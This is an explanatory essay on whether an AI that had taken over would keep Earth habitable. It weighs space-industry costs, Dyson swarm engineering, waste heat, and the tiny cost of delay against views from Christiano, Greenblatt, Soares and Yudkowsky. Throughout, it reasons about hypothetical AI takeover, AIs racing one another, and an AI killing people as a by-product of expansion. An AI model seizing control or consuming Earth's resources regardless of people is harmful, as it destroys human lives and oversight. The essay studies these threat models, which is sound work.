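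But electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs. A one-gigawatt centre on the ground takes $35 billion to $60 billion to build and uses only about $0.6 billion of energy a year, according to van Berkel. Free energy would therefore save about $3 billion over the five years that such a satellite lasts. Larger savings would have to come from the ground centre's electrical and cooling equipment, which costs $19 billion to $28 billion, but satellites need their own versions of both. Forethought assumes that about 9 per cent of a satellite's chips fail each year and that nobody replaces them, so the operator has to launch about 40 per cent more supporting hardware.

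Most independent estimates still put the cost of data centers in orbit at about three times the cost on the ground. TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality* cites a public model by Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda, which puts the cost of one gigawatt over five years at $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts the orbital version at $170 billion, also more than three times its figure for the ground. The two orbital totals differ so much that they must include different things, so the similar ratios are weaker evidence than they appear.

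News reports also disagree about what Wood Mackenzie thinks would close the gap. Financial Express' *AI’s power hunger sparks race for space data centres* says the total cost in orbit would have to fall by about 70 per cent, while Mint's *SpaceX’s $2.9 trillion value is built on AI data centers* says launch costs would have to fall by that much. The first version fits the numbers better. Launches and satellites together make up about $100 billion of the $170 billion total. Even if launches made up all of that $100 billion, cutting their cost by 70 per cent would only bring the total down to $100 billion, nearly twice the cost on the ground.

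Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that a satellite weighs about 40 kilograms for each kilowatt it delivers to its computers. To match ground infrastructure that costs $10,000 to $40,000 a kilowatt, the satellite can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 a kilogram to build and launch. At Falcon 9 prices, the launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that much. This test is stricter than Google's, which compares only the cost of launching with the cost of electricity on the ground.

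Van Berkel is less worried about launch costs. He calculates that at $200 a kilogram, launching one gigawatt of computing would cost $2 billion, which is modest next to the cost of a data centre. His objection is that satellites can exchange data by laser with only a few neighbours at a time, whereas cables in a data centre link thousands of computers at once. He concludes that satellites might be able to run finished AI models but are unlikely to compete at training the largest ones.

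Forecasts of when computing in orbit will cost the same as on Earth range widely. Forethought expects orbital data centres to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, but not to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) puts cost parity in the late 2030s. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* (November 2026) reports that a Google executive in charge of energy for data centres said computing in space could cost up to 100 times as much as on Earth. That is far above the other estimates, but Google is pursuing the idea itself.

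### From human prices to an AI's costs

Prices in 2026 are a fair guide to an AI's first steps because, whatever it plans, it has to start with existing rockets and with chips from factories on Earth, both of which are scarce. For that period, premise 4 looks correct for nearly everything except sunlight, and computing is still cheaper on Earth even though less sunlight is available there.

Prices are a poorer guide to what happens once machines build more machines. A price includes wages, profits, insurance and the cost of delay, and an AI in control of its own industry would pay few of these. Some reasons for going to orbit would also disappear, such as avoiding local planning disputes and waits of up to seven years to connect to the American grid.

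The physical quantities behind the prices would remain. An AI might build lighter satellites and better engines, but it would still have to carry mass, burn fuel and wait for its machines to arrive. For each kilogram, it would count the work its machines could otherwise have done, above all building more machines. Metzger and colleagues point out that a robotic industry in space could build power satellites without any launches from Earth. This would eliminate launch costs, the largest item in today's estimates. At that stage, new factories in space would no longer need Earth.

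The difficulty is Earth's head start. Suppose an AI could set up a finished version of the lunar industry immediately. It might have to land up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment, which would take about 1,600 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes to low orbit. That is roughly five times the number of orbital launches attempted worldwide in 2025. By the study's figures, the lunar industry would start with about 32 megawatts of power and triple every year, while industry on Earth would start with the 20 million megawatts that people use now and, at the rate assumed earlier, double every year.

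After ten years, the industry in space would have grown 59,000-fold but would still use only a tenth as much energy as people do today. Industry on Earth would be a thousand times larger than it is now, and its heat would be enough to make much of the planet uninhabitable. Sending a hundred times as much equipment at the start would put the industry in space only about four years ahead.

Both growth rates are guesses. If factories multiplied much faster in space than on the ground, perhaps because sunlight there is steady and land is free, the order could change. If industry in space grew tenfold every year, it would overtake industry on Earth in about eight years, just before the ground became too hot for people. But better machines would speed up growth in both places. Forethought speculates that the pressure to grow quickly could also lead to aggressive use of Earth's oil and gas for a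 one-time boost, which would delay the move to space.

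## Would an AI that built in space leave Earth habitable?

Even if the critics are right and an AI moves its growth off Earth while its heat here is still harmless, it might later come back to take Earth apart, or its solar collectors might block Earth's sunlight. How serious these dangers are depends on how much material a Dyson swarm needs, where it orbits and where its waste heat goes.

### Turning Mercury into a swarm

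*Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 preprint by Armstrong and Sandberg, describes how to build a complete Dyson swarm from the planet Mercury within a few decades. The paper is mainly about aliens, and why it is puzzling that no probes seem to have reached our galaxy if a civilisation could easily send them. Launching the probes would take the power of a Dyson swarm, so the paper works out how to build one.

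In the plan, machines on Mercury dig up material and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers. A factory turns it into collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam energy back to Mercury, and the machines use that energy to launch more. The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable energy.
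- A tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet. The rest breaks chemical bonds, processes the material or goes to waste.
- Turning the material into collectors and putting them in place takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

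A simplified calculation shows why the work goes so fast. A square kilometre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives 9 gigawatts of sunlight. Of this, 3 gigawatts reach the planet and 300 megawatts go into lifting material. Lifting each kilogram takes about 9 megajoules, so the machines lift 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. If each five-year cycle multiplies the area by 670, six cycles would cover the whole sphere.

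Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. They note that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback works. If the machines lifted a tenth as much, the simplified calculation would give about 46 years instead of 30.

People on Earth would get the warning late. The last material needs another five years to become working collectors, so Earth would keep nearly all its sunlight for three decades, then lose most of it within a few years.

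### The heat objection

The plan sets no limit on Mercury's surface temperature. A blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, points out that towards the end of the disassembly, a large part of the Sun's power would be going into Mercury. If all of the Sun's power went there and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvins to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material listed in the post melts at about 4,000 kelvins. The iron and rock under the machines melt at around 2,000 kelvins and boil at around 3,000.

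The post therefore asks how long the work would take if the surface had to stay below a given temperature, which by the Stefan-Boltzmann law limits the heat each square metre can radiate. Suppose the machines waste one joule for every joule they put into lifting. Then the power that goes into lifting cannot exceed the heat that the whole surface radiates, and the shortest possible time is

time = binding energy ÷ (surface area × heat radiated per square metre).

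A planet's binding energy is the energy needed to take it apart against its own gravity. For a ball of uniform density it is ⅗*GM*²/*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass and *R* the radius. Armstrong and Sandberg give 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules for Mercury. The formula gives 2.2 × 10³² joules for Earth, and Earth's dense core raises the true figure by about a tenth. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) puts Earth's binding energy at around 10³² joules, or several days of the Sun's output.

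| Body | Binding energy | Time in which the Sun radiates as much | Shortest time at 1,000 K | Shortest time at 3,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² J | 7 days | 250,000 years | 3,000 years |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 80 minutes | 13,000 years | 170 years |
| Ceres | 7.5 × 10²⁵ J | 0.2 seconds | 15 years | 10 weeks |

Even at 4,000 kelvins, where the most heat-resistant material melts, dismantling Mercury would take more than 50 years. All these times should be two-thirds longer, because the planet's surface shrinks as the work goes on. Armstrong and Sandberg also allow nine joules for other purposes for every joule of lifting. If all nine became heat on the planet, the times in the table would be nine times as long.

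*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* describes several ways around the limit but presents most of them as doubtful. One is to throw rock only a few hundred metres up and catch it in a massive metal scoop that passes close to the ground. Much of the heat would then go into the scoop, which could cool off in space. Another is to boil the planet away without machinery. At 97,000 kelvins, iron atoms move at about 6 kilometres per second on average, faster than Mercury's escape speed of 4.3. But this requires a swarm that is already nearly complete, and the AI would have to collect the gas afterwards. It would work even less well on Earth, because the same power would heat Earth to about 60,000 kelvins, at which iron atoms move at less than half of Earth's escape speed.

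A better answer is to use less of Mercury. According to *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), collecting 1 per cent of the Sun's power with foil half a millimetre thick would take 0.7 per cent of Mercury's mass. That much power is nearly 200 billion times what people use today. Lifting the outermost 0.7 per cent of the planet takes about 1.2 per cent of its binding energy, so under the heat limit it would take at least about 160 years at 1,000 kelvins, or two years at 3,000.

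Thinner collectors would save far more. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by a stiffer frame. Without the frame, enough iron film to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a thousandth of Mercury's mass. The machines could lift that in about 22 years without heating the surface above 1,000 kelvins. So the objection refutes the claim that an AI could use up Mercury in 31 years, at least with solid machines on the surface, but it may not delay the swarm much.

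### Why Earth would be a late choice

For bodies of the same density, the shortest time in the table rises with the cube of the radius, because a larger body has stronger gravity and less surface per tonne to radiate from. Earth is 2.6 times as wide as Mercury and slightly denser, so it takes 18 times as long.

Small bodies are much easier to take apart than planets. If gravity were the only obstacle, an AI could take apart an asteroid one kilometre across in about a second, with the surface radiating waste heat at 1,000 kelvins. In practice, cutting and refining the rock would limit the speed, but the AI could work on thousands of asteroids at once, each with its own surface to radiate heat.

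The asteroids' drawback is their small total mass, about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms for the whole belt, or less than a hundredth of Mercury's. That is far too little to surround the Sun with half-millimetre sheet at Mercury's distance, but about seven times what a bare thin film there would need. The AI would have to bring the material inwards, because a complete swarm at the belt's distance would need about 50 times the area, and the belt does not hold enough material for that even as film.

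Earth weighs as much as 18 Mercurys, so a swarm of this kind would never need it. Once the collectors catch all the light, adding more provides no extra energy. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) finds that even for complete spheres, using more material than a small sphere needs brings extremely small returns.

An AI might still want Earth's mass for other things, such as computers or spacecraft, and it might build heavier structures than these designs. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* cites an estimate that a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance would use up both Mercury and Venus. An AI that had used up Venus would have reason to consider using Earth too, which is only slightly heavier.

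If the AI did start on Earth, people could not live there while it worked. To keep its waste heat to 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, enough to eventually cause about 2°C of warming, it would have to spread the work over six billion years.

### Earth's share of the light

At a distance *d* from the Sun, sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*², so its share of the light is (*R*/2*d*)². If *R* is 6,371 kilometres and *d* is 149.6 million kilometres, that share is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

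Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this figure for what an AI would give up by leaving a hole in a Dyson shell. But the figure covers only the light that reaches Earth, and a hole that lets all of that light through has to take up a much larger fraction of the shell than the fraction of sunlight that Earth receives. The Sun is a disc half a degree across in our sky, and full daylight includes light from every part of it. The rays from that disc to Earth form a long cone, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other, and anything inside it blocks some of our sunlight.

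Mercury's average distance is 38.7 per cent of the way from the Sun to Earth. The Sun's radius is about 696,000 kilometres, so the radius of the cone there is

0.613 × 696,000 + 0.387 × 6,371 ≈ 429,000 kilometres.

A circular gap of that size takes up (429,000 ÷ (2 × 57.9 million))² of the sphere, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. This is 30,000 times Earth's share of the light, because nearly all the sunlight passing through the gap misses Earth. In the analogy with Bernard Arnault's fortune, the $77 becomes $2.3 million.

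The gap also has to follow Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance go round the Sun in 88 days while Earth takes a year, so leaving out a fixed group of collectors would not help. If Anyone Builds It says gaps would be possible but not easy, partly because of this difference in speed. Each collector could turn edge-on while it crosses the cone. If the orbits point in all directions, an average collector would cross about once in thirty years, for about four hours, which averages to seven minutes of lost sunlight a year.

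Another idea is to leave a band of the sphere empty all the way round, so that Earth always faces a gap. The band would have to extend 429,000 kilometres above and below the plane of Earth's orbit, and would take up 0.74 per cent of the sphere. But no collector in an ordinary orbit could stay out of the band, because every orbit around the Sun crosses that plane. The AI would need collectors that hover on either side of the band, held up by the pressure of sunlight. Even a perfect mirror could hover this way only if it weighed less than about 1.5 grams per square metre, a fifth of the weight of the thin iron film.

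Some calculations give much smaller gaps because they treat the Sun as a point, which makes the cone only as wide as Earth appears from the Sun.

| What the AI leaves open at Mercury's distance | If the Sun were a point | With the Sun's real size |
|---|---|---|
| A gap that follows Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A permanent band | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |

The point calculation would be a poor guide for an engineer, because a gap of the width it gives would let through less than a ten-thousandth of normal daylight.

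The gap would also need upkeep, as would the swarm itself. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that collectors on completely random orbits around a star would smash one another to pieces within about a year. An AI would have to arrange the orbits carefully and correct them constantly, so keeping Earth's gap open would add one more rule to a control system it needs anyway. If it stopped applying that rule, drifting collectors would begin to shade Earth again.

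### Replacing the light

An AI that wanted Earth to have sunlight would not have to leave a gap in its Dyson swarm. The forum question *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* asks what would happen to Earth if a moderately nice AI left it alone but turned the rest of the solar system into a swarm. Its author notes that an AI that nice could probably also redirect sunlight to Earth with little effort.

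Mirrors at Mercury's distance would take up about as much of the swarm as the gap would. A mirror cannot make the Sun look brighter than it is, so to give Earth full daylight, the mirrors would have to fill as much of our sky as the Sun does now.

Lighting Earth with lamps would take much less sunlight than leaving a gap in the swarm. Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If a third of the energy that the swarm catches arrives as electricity, and lamps near Earth turn half of that into light, the AI has to catch six times what Earth receives. That is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output, about 5,000 times less than the gap lets through. The AI would also have to build the lamps and keep them running, but the example shows that the sunlight it gives up could be close to the amount Earth receives. The same is true of a gap if a second set of collectors farther out catches the light that would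 miss Earth.

The same machinery could keep Earth habitable for longer. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* proposes using 1 per cent of the Sun's power to remove matter from the Sun, so that it ages more slowly. In the paper's simulation, Earth stays in the zone where liquid water is possible for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

### Freezing or overheating

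The sources seem to disagree about what happens to Earth if the AI does nothing to protect it. Nate Soares writes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the biosphere will freeze over once the AI wraps the Sun in a Dyson sphere. According to a note on If Anyone Builds It, infrared radiation from the solar panels would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), part of a search for alien swarms by their heat, starts from conservation of energy, which requires a civilisation living on starlight to get rid of as much power as it collects. As on Earth, the energy ends up as waste heat unless it leaves in another form. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* gives radio waves as an example, and launching probes would be another.

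So if a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiates its heat evenly in all directions, Earth receives as much power as before. But that power arrives as infrared, and Earth absorbs almost all of it, whereas it reflects 30 per cent of sunlight. The table compares the 238 watts per square metre that Earth absorbs now with what it would absorb under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Sunlight (W/m²) | Infrared (W/m²) | Total (W/m²) | Result |
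|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, heat spread evenly | 0 | 340 | 340 | Dark, and possibly very hot |
| No gap, a third of the energy leaves as probes or radio waves | 0 | 227 | 227 | Dark, with about as much heat as now |
| No gap, heat aimed away from Earth | 0 | 0 | 0 | Earth freezes |
| Gap for Earth, heat spread evenly | 238 | 340 | 578 | The oceans eventually boil away |
| Gap for Earth, heat aimed away from Earth | 238 | 0 | 238 | As now |

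Soares is right if the swarm sends its heat away from Earth, or if the AI takes the Sun apart, which he also mentions. With no sunlight and no infrared, the top hundred metres of the sea would cool to freezing point in about a year. The surface would eventually fall to about 30 kelvins (−240°C), where Earth's internal heat would hold it. An AI might aim its heat to avoid detection. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) suggests that a civilisation could do this by pointing its waste heat away from stars where someone might be watching.

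The warning about overheating applies to a swarm with a gap that lets sunlight through to Earth. Earth would then receive its normal sunlight plus the swarm's heat, almost twice the 300 watts or so per square metre that an atmosphere full of steam can radiate. To keep the warming to about 2°C, the AI would have to divert more than 99 per cent of the infrared heading for Earth. Without that, a gap would kill people faster than having no gap might. Lamps raise the same problem, since they also add light to a planet that the swarm is already heating.

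Without a gap, the temperature is harder to predict. Even 340 watts is more than a steam-filled atmosphere can radiate, so the oceans might boil away if most of the infrared reached the sea. But greenhouse gases would absorb much of the infrared high in the air, where the heat could escape into space more easily. If an AI also burned fuel from the planets, as *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* says a civilisation might for a time, its heat could exceed the Sun's output, and the infrared figures would rise.

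A mild temperature would not save people if the sky stayed dark. Crops turn roughly 1 per cent of the light they receive into food, so supplying the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on would take 80,000 gigawatts of lamplight, which is four times the total energy people use today.

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block our sunlight, but it would surround Earth with warm panels. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) concludes that only a sphere beyond Earth's orbit could let life here continue while keeping its solar panels cool enough to work well, and that Earth would still need a way to control its temperature. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports his figure of 140°C of warming for a complete swarm. The heat balance used above gives that figure for a swarm at about 1.2 times Earth's distance from the Sun. At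 2.13 times Earth's distance, it gives about 65°C of warming, which is still far too much.

Peters therefore suggests a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22 per cent of a sphere at that distance, turn 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3°C. The low warming figure seems to depend on panels that lose most of their heat from a black outer face. If they radiated equally from both sides, a simple heat balance would give about 8°C of warming.

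This swarm would also need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. All the silicate rock in Mercury weighs about 1.0 × 10²³ kilograms, and much of that is oxygen. Unless the AI could make the panels several times thinner, it would have to get the silicon from a larger planet.

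## How much would an AI lose by keeping Earth habitable?

An AI that kept Earth habitable would give up some of the planet's material, a little sunlight and some time. If it wanted to spread to other galaxies, the lost time would matter far more than the rest. Limiting heat and pollution on Earth would slow its early growth and delay its first intergalactic spacecraft. During that delay, the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach.

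The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a probe sent today could still reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimates that there are about 20 billion of them, with at least 10²¹ stars. He also estimates that 98 per cent of the matter there is dark matter or thin gas between galaxies, which an AI might never be able to use. Even if only the other 2 per cent counts, a delay of about two billionths of a second puts as much matter out of reach as Earth contains. Earth's material is therefore valuable to such an AI mainly because it saves time.

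The AI would also lose little by leaving a gap in a swarm of solar collectors so that sunlight could reach Earth. If it needed a year to collect the energy for its launches, the gap would add about seven minutes.

### What a year of delay costs

Light that leaves Earth now can eventually reach galaxies that are 16.5 billion light years away today, but no farther, because the space in between keeps stretching. Light that leaves a year later falls about one light year short of that. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times the proportional loss of radius:

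yearly loss ≈ 3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. Slower spacecraft can reach only a smaller sphere, but that sphere shrinks more slowly, so the share lost each year is nearly the same at any speed above 2 per cent of the speed of light.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
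| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion | Less than a hundredth of one |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion | A quarter of one |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion | 3 |
| Five years | 1 part in 1 billion | 15 |
| One million years | 1 part in 5,000 | 3 million |

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that sparing Earth would delay an AI, and that delay matters because galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. But a year's delay loses only a very small share of the reachable galaxies. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) thinks this relative loss is what matters, and sees no need for humanity to rush. He estimates that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft even one part in five billion faster.

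The yearly loss from delay is a share of all the galaxies the AI could ever reach. It is easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's figure for leaving Earth its sunlight, one part in 2.2 billion, which is a share of the Sun's light alone.

The calculation assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), there is a limit on what light can reach only if the acceleration continues. If it stopped, a delay would put no galaxy permanently out of reach. The calculation also assumes that nobody else is claiming galaxies. If other civilisations started about a billion light years apart, expanded at nearly the speed of light and kept whatever they reached first, a year's delay would lose about one part in 300 million, some 17 times as much as without competitors.

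### How long the delay would be

In his 2023 reply to Soares, Paul Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. He thought keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, gives similar figures. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually obtain.

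Christiano offers his numbers as guesses, and Greenblatt warns that his notes are "pretty low-effort" and that the topic is very speculative. Neither shows how he estimated the length of the delay.

The step from delay to lost resources is easier to check. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion of the resources, and a year's delay one part in five billion. Both losses are within Christiano's range, which corresponds to delays of about two days to five years. Both are also below Greenblatt's figure of one part in a billion, which would take a five-year delay to reach.

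A simple model shows what determines the length of the delay. Suppose an AI's industry on Earth starts at today's global energy use and doubles every year. Each year, the AI sends the same small share of that industry into space, where the equipment builds copies of itself. An AI that ignores people stops growing on Earth after twelve doublings, when its heat is close to what the planet absorbs from the Sun. A more careful AI stops after six, when its heat would eventually warm Earth by about 2°C. The table shows how far the careful AI's industry in space falls behind the other's, and what happens if the careful AI never expands on Earth.

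| Yearly growth of industry in space | Delay if Earth's industry stops at 64 times today's | Delay if it stays at today's size |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| Triples | 2 weeks | 7.5 months |
| Grows tenfold | 2 minutes | 19 days |

Most of these delays are short because the first shipments matter most. If industry in space triples every year, a tonne of equipment that arrives at the start grows to more than 500,000 tonnes in twelve years. Industry on Earth grows only about 4,000-fold in the same time. The later shipments that the careful AI forgoes are larger but have less time to multiply.

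The table also shows why an AI would lose less by sparing Earth if growth in space were faster. Christiano remarked that the delay would be hours or days if AI developed as quickly as MIRI expects, though he finds MIRI's view implausible.

An important assumption in the model is optimistic, namely that equipment in space can copy itself from the first year. If the equipment couldn't copy itself until the tenth year, perhaps because it needed chips from Earth, the delay would grow from two weeks to nearly two years. That is longer than Greenblatt considers likely, but the AI would still lose less than a billionth of the reachable universe. The model also omits the farmland that a careful AI would have to leave alone.

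Christiano equates a trillionth of humanity's resources with about $100 a year. On that scale, a month's delay would be like humanity as a whole giving up about $1,700 a year.

### Saving people without saving Earth

An AI that wanted people to survive would not have to preserve the planet. Greenblatt describes three things it could save, each requiring it to give up a different amount of resources. Saving digital copies of people would require the least. The AI would scan their brains, run their minds on computers and use the rest of Earth as it liked. He estimates that it would give up about a trillionth of its resources, or possibly less, which is about what it would lose from a two-day delay. Philosophers disagree about whether such a copy would be the same person. Greenblatt counts copying as survival only if the person agrees to it or would accept it after reflection, and otherwise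 as death.

Keeping living people in shelters would take more energy. Eight billion bodies at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts, which is less than one part in 400 trillion of the Sun's output. But growing their food under lamps would take about 80,000 gigawatts, or four times the world's current energy use.

An AI whose industry had doubled twice would need all its power for those lamps. After twelve doublings, it would need only a thousandth of its power for them. Shelters for everyone would therefore take the largest share of the AI's power in the early years, when it has the most to gain from fast growth. Leaving people on their farms, where sunlight grows the crops, would slow its growth less until it needed the land or made the planet too hot.

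The AI could also shelter fewer people. Growing food for 10,000 people would take about 100 megawatts of lamplight, a tenth of the power a large data centre uses. An AI that wanted the human species to continue, but did not care about individuals, might save that many and let everyone else die.

Preserving the living Earth would take the most resources of the three, because it limits the AI's heat, pollution and use of land. Greenblatt still expects it to take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. But he notes that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in a shelter. The cheapest-atoms argument could then be right that Earth becomes unlivable, even though humanity survived.

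### An impatient AI

An AI loses one part in 60 billion from a month's delay only if it values reaching a galaxy later as much as reaching it sooner. If it instead values anything that happens a year later 1 per cent less, it loses about one part in 1,200 of everything it hopes to achieve, which is 50 million times as much.

Greenblatt's example of significant impatience is an AI that would lose more than one part in a million of the future's value if it were delayed by a month. An AI would be that impatient if it valued the future only about 0.0012 per cent less for each year of waiting.

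Impatience also changes which resources the AI values. If it discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, something that happens in 10,000 years is worth less than 10⁻⁴³ times as much as the same thing now. The centre of our galaxy is about 26,000 light years away, so the AI would have almost no interest in it or in other galaxies. It would care mainly about what it could build near the Sun in the next few centuries. Earth's material and sunlight would be a much larger share of that total than of the reachable universe, so the AI would have more reason to use them.

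An impatient AI might be less likely to take over. Greenblatt argues that it would gain less from a takeover whose benefits took years to arrive, and would more readily accept a deal with people that gave it something now.

### A race between AIs

Even patient AIs can lose a lot from a short delay if they are competing. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and sparing Earth would set either of them back by a month. If only one spares Earth, its industry ends up half the size of its rival's, so it has a third of the total instead of half. The total hardly changes, since the delay puts at most one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe out of reach.

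If two rival AIs both hold back from using Earth, each keeps half. But each gets a larger share by using Earth, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both have a reason to use it. An AI that holds back alone may not save people, because its rival can still use up the planet.

The loss also depends on how fast the industries grow. If the two industries double only once a year, an AI that holds back for a month while its rival does not gets 48.6 per cent instead of 50. Faster growth increases this loss, because the rival pulls further ahead in the same month. An AI without rivals loses less from a delay when growth is faster, because it catches up sooner.

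Even a small lead in resources might let one competitor claim everything. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) considers two groups from the same planet that each try to settle as much of the universe as possible. The group with more resources can send probes to all the same destinations and use its extra energy to make them faster, so they arrive first everywhere. This assumes that each group knows the other's plans and that nobody can seize a place that someone else has settled.

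Over intergalactic distances, the advantage comes from having a larger industry to power the launches, and the head start itself matters very little. On a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a probe that leaves a month later can catch up if it is about one part in 12 billion faster.

The richer group can also lose its lead. Collisions with dust and gas limit how fast probes can travel, and once both groups reach that limit, extra energy no longer helps the richer one. The weaker group can also catch up by collecting more resources before it sets out for distant targets. In one of Sandberg's examples, the stronger group starts with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and takes 240 years to reach a target 200 light years away. The weaker group would need 361 years if it set out directly, but it arrives after 214 years if it settles nearby systems first and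 uses their resources for a faster launch. It loses if it spends less than 7 years or more than 40 on this first stage, or if the stronger group also settles nearby systems first.

Christiano considered war or competition between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If Soares is right, the AI in control would have no rival and could accept a month's delay. AIs of similar strength could also agree to spare Earth and check that the others complied. Each would then keep the same share as before, and none would fall behind in the race by sparing Earth.

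### Why a low cost does not protect people from an indifferent AI

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's reasoning implies that a wholly indifferent AI would do better to use Earth, whether sparing it meant losing a quarter of a galaxy or a single star. *But why would the AI kill us?* is explicitly about an AI that is "truly indifferent" to people. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with full control and no reason at all to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

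*If Anyone Builds It* likewise argues that an AI would spare the 800 gigawatts needed to feed people only if it cared more about their survival, or its consequences, than about anything else it could do with that power.

If an AI has some concern for people, the size of the loss determines how much concern is enough for it to keep Earth habitable. A patient AI without rivals would need to value doing so at more than about one part in 60 billion of everything else it could gain. Whether this is a low bar depends on how the concern is measured. A commenter on the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of the reachable universe is still at least a galaxy, which an AI might value far more than it values people.

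Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. He accepted that a small preference for preserving Earth could be outweighed by what the AI would have to give up. So an AI can care about people a little and still kill them. For example, if it values their survival as much as a million stars, it will not give up a quarter of a galaxy for them, since that contains tens of billions of stars.

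## Would an AI pay a very small cost to spare Earth?

Both sides agree that an AI that gave no weight to life on Earth would not accept even a month's delay to spare it. They disagree about premise 2, that the AI is indifferent. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt think an AI could easily end up with a slight concern for people, even if nobody managed to design it in, and that this might be enough for it to spare Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that any such concern would be absent or directed at something other than living people. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, so much of the evidence comes from how people treat weaker creatures.

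### Why an AI might care a little

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that most minds have messy preferences rather than a single clean goal, and that there are many ways for an AI to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He could see the chance of that being as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

Messiness could make an AI more likely to be kind. Suppose one goal in a thousand includes some kindness to people. An AI with one goal would then have a 0.1 per cent chance of being at all kind. If it had a thousand unrelated wants, the chance that at least one was kind would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. But this assumes that the wants are independent, and they may not be, because the same training process would have produced all of them.

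Christiano also argues from human behaviour. He thinks most societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. In the discussion under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he claimed that people devote well over a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. By his estimate, a millionth is about $100 million a year, and the United States spends more than ten times that on its national parks. But parks also please visitors, so their budgets overstate what people give up for animals.

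In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that AIs that had taken over would be about 85 per cent likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and that there is about a 20 per cent chance such a motive would not be enough. Multiplying 85 per cent by 80 per cent gives a 68 per cent chance that the motive would exist and be enough, which he rounds to 70.

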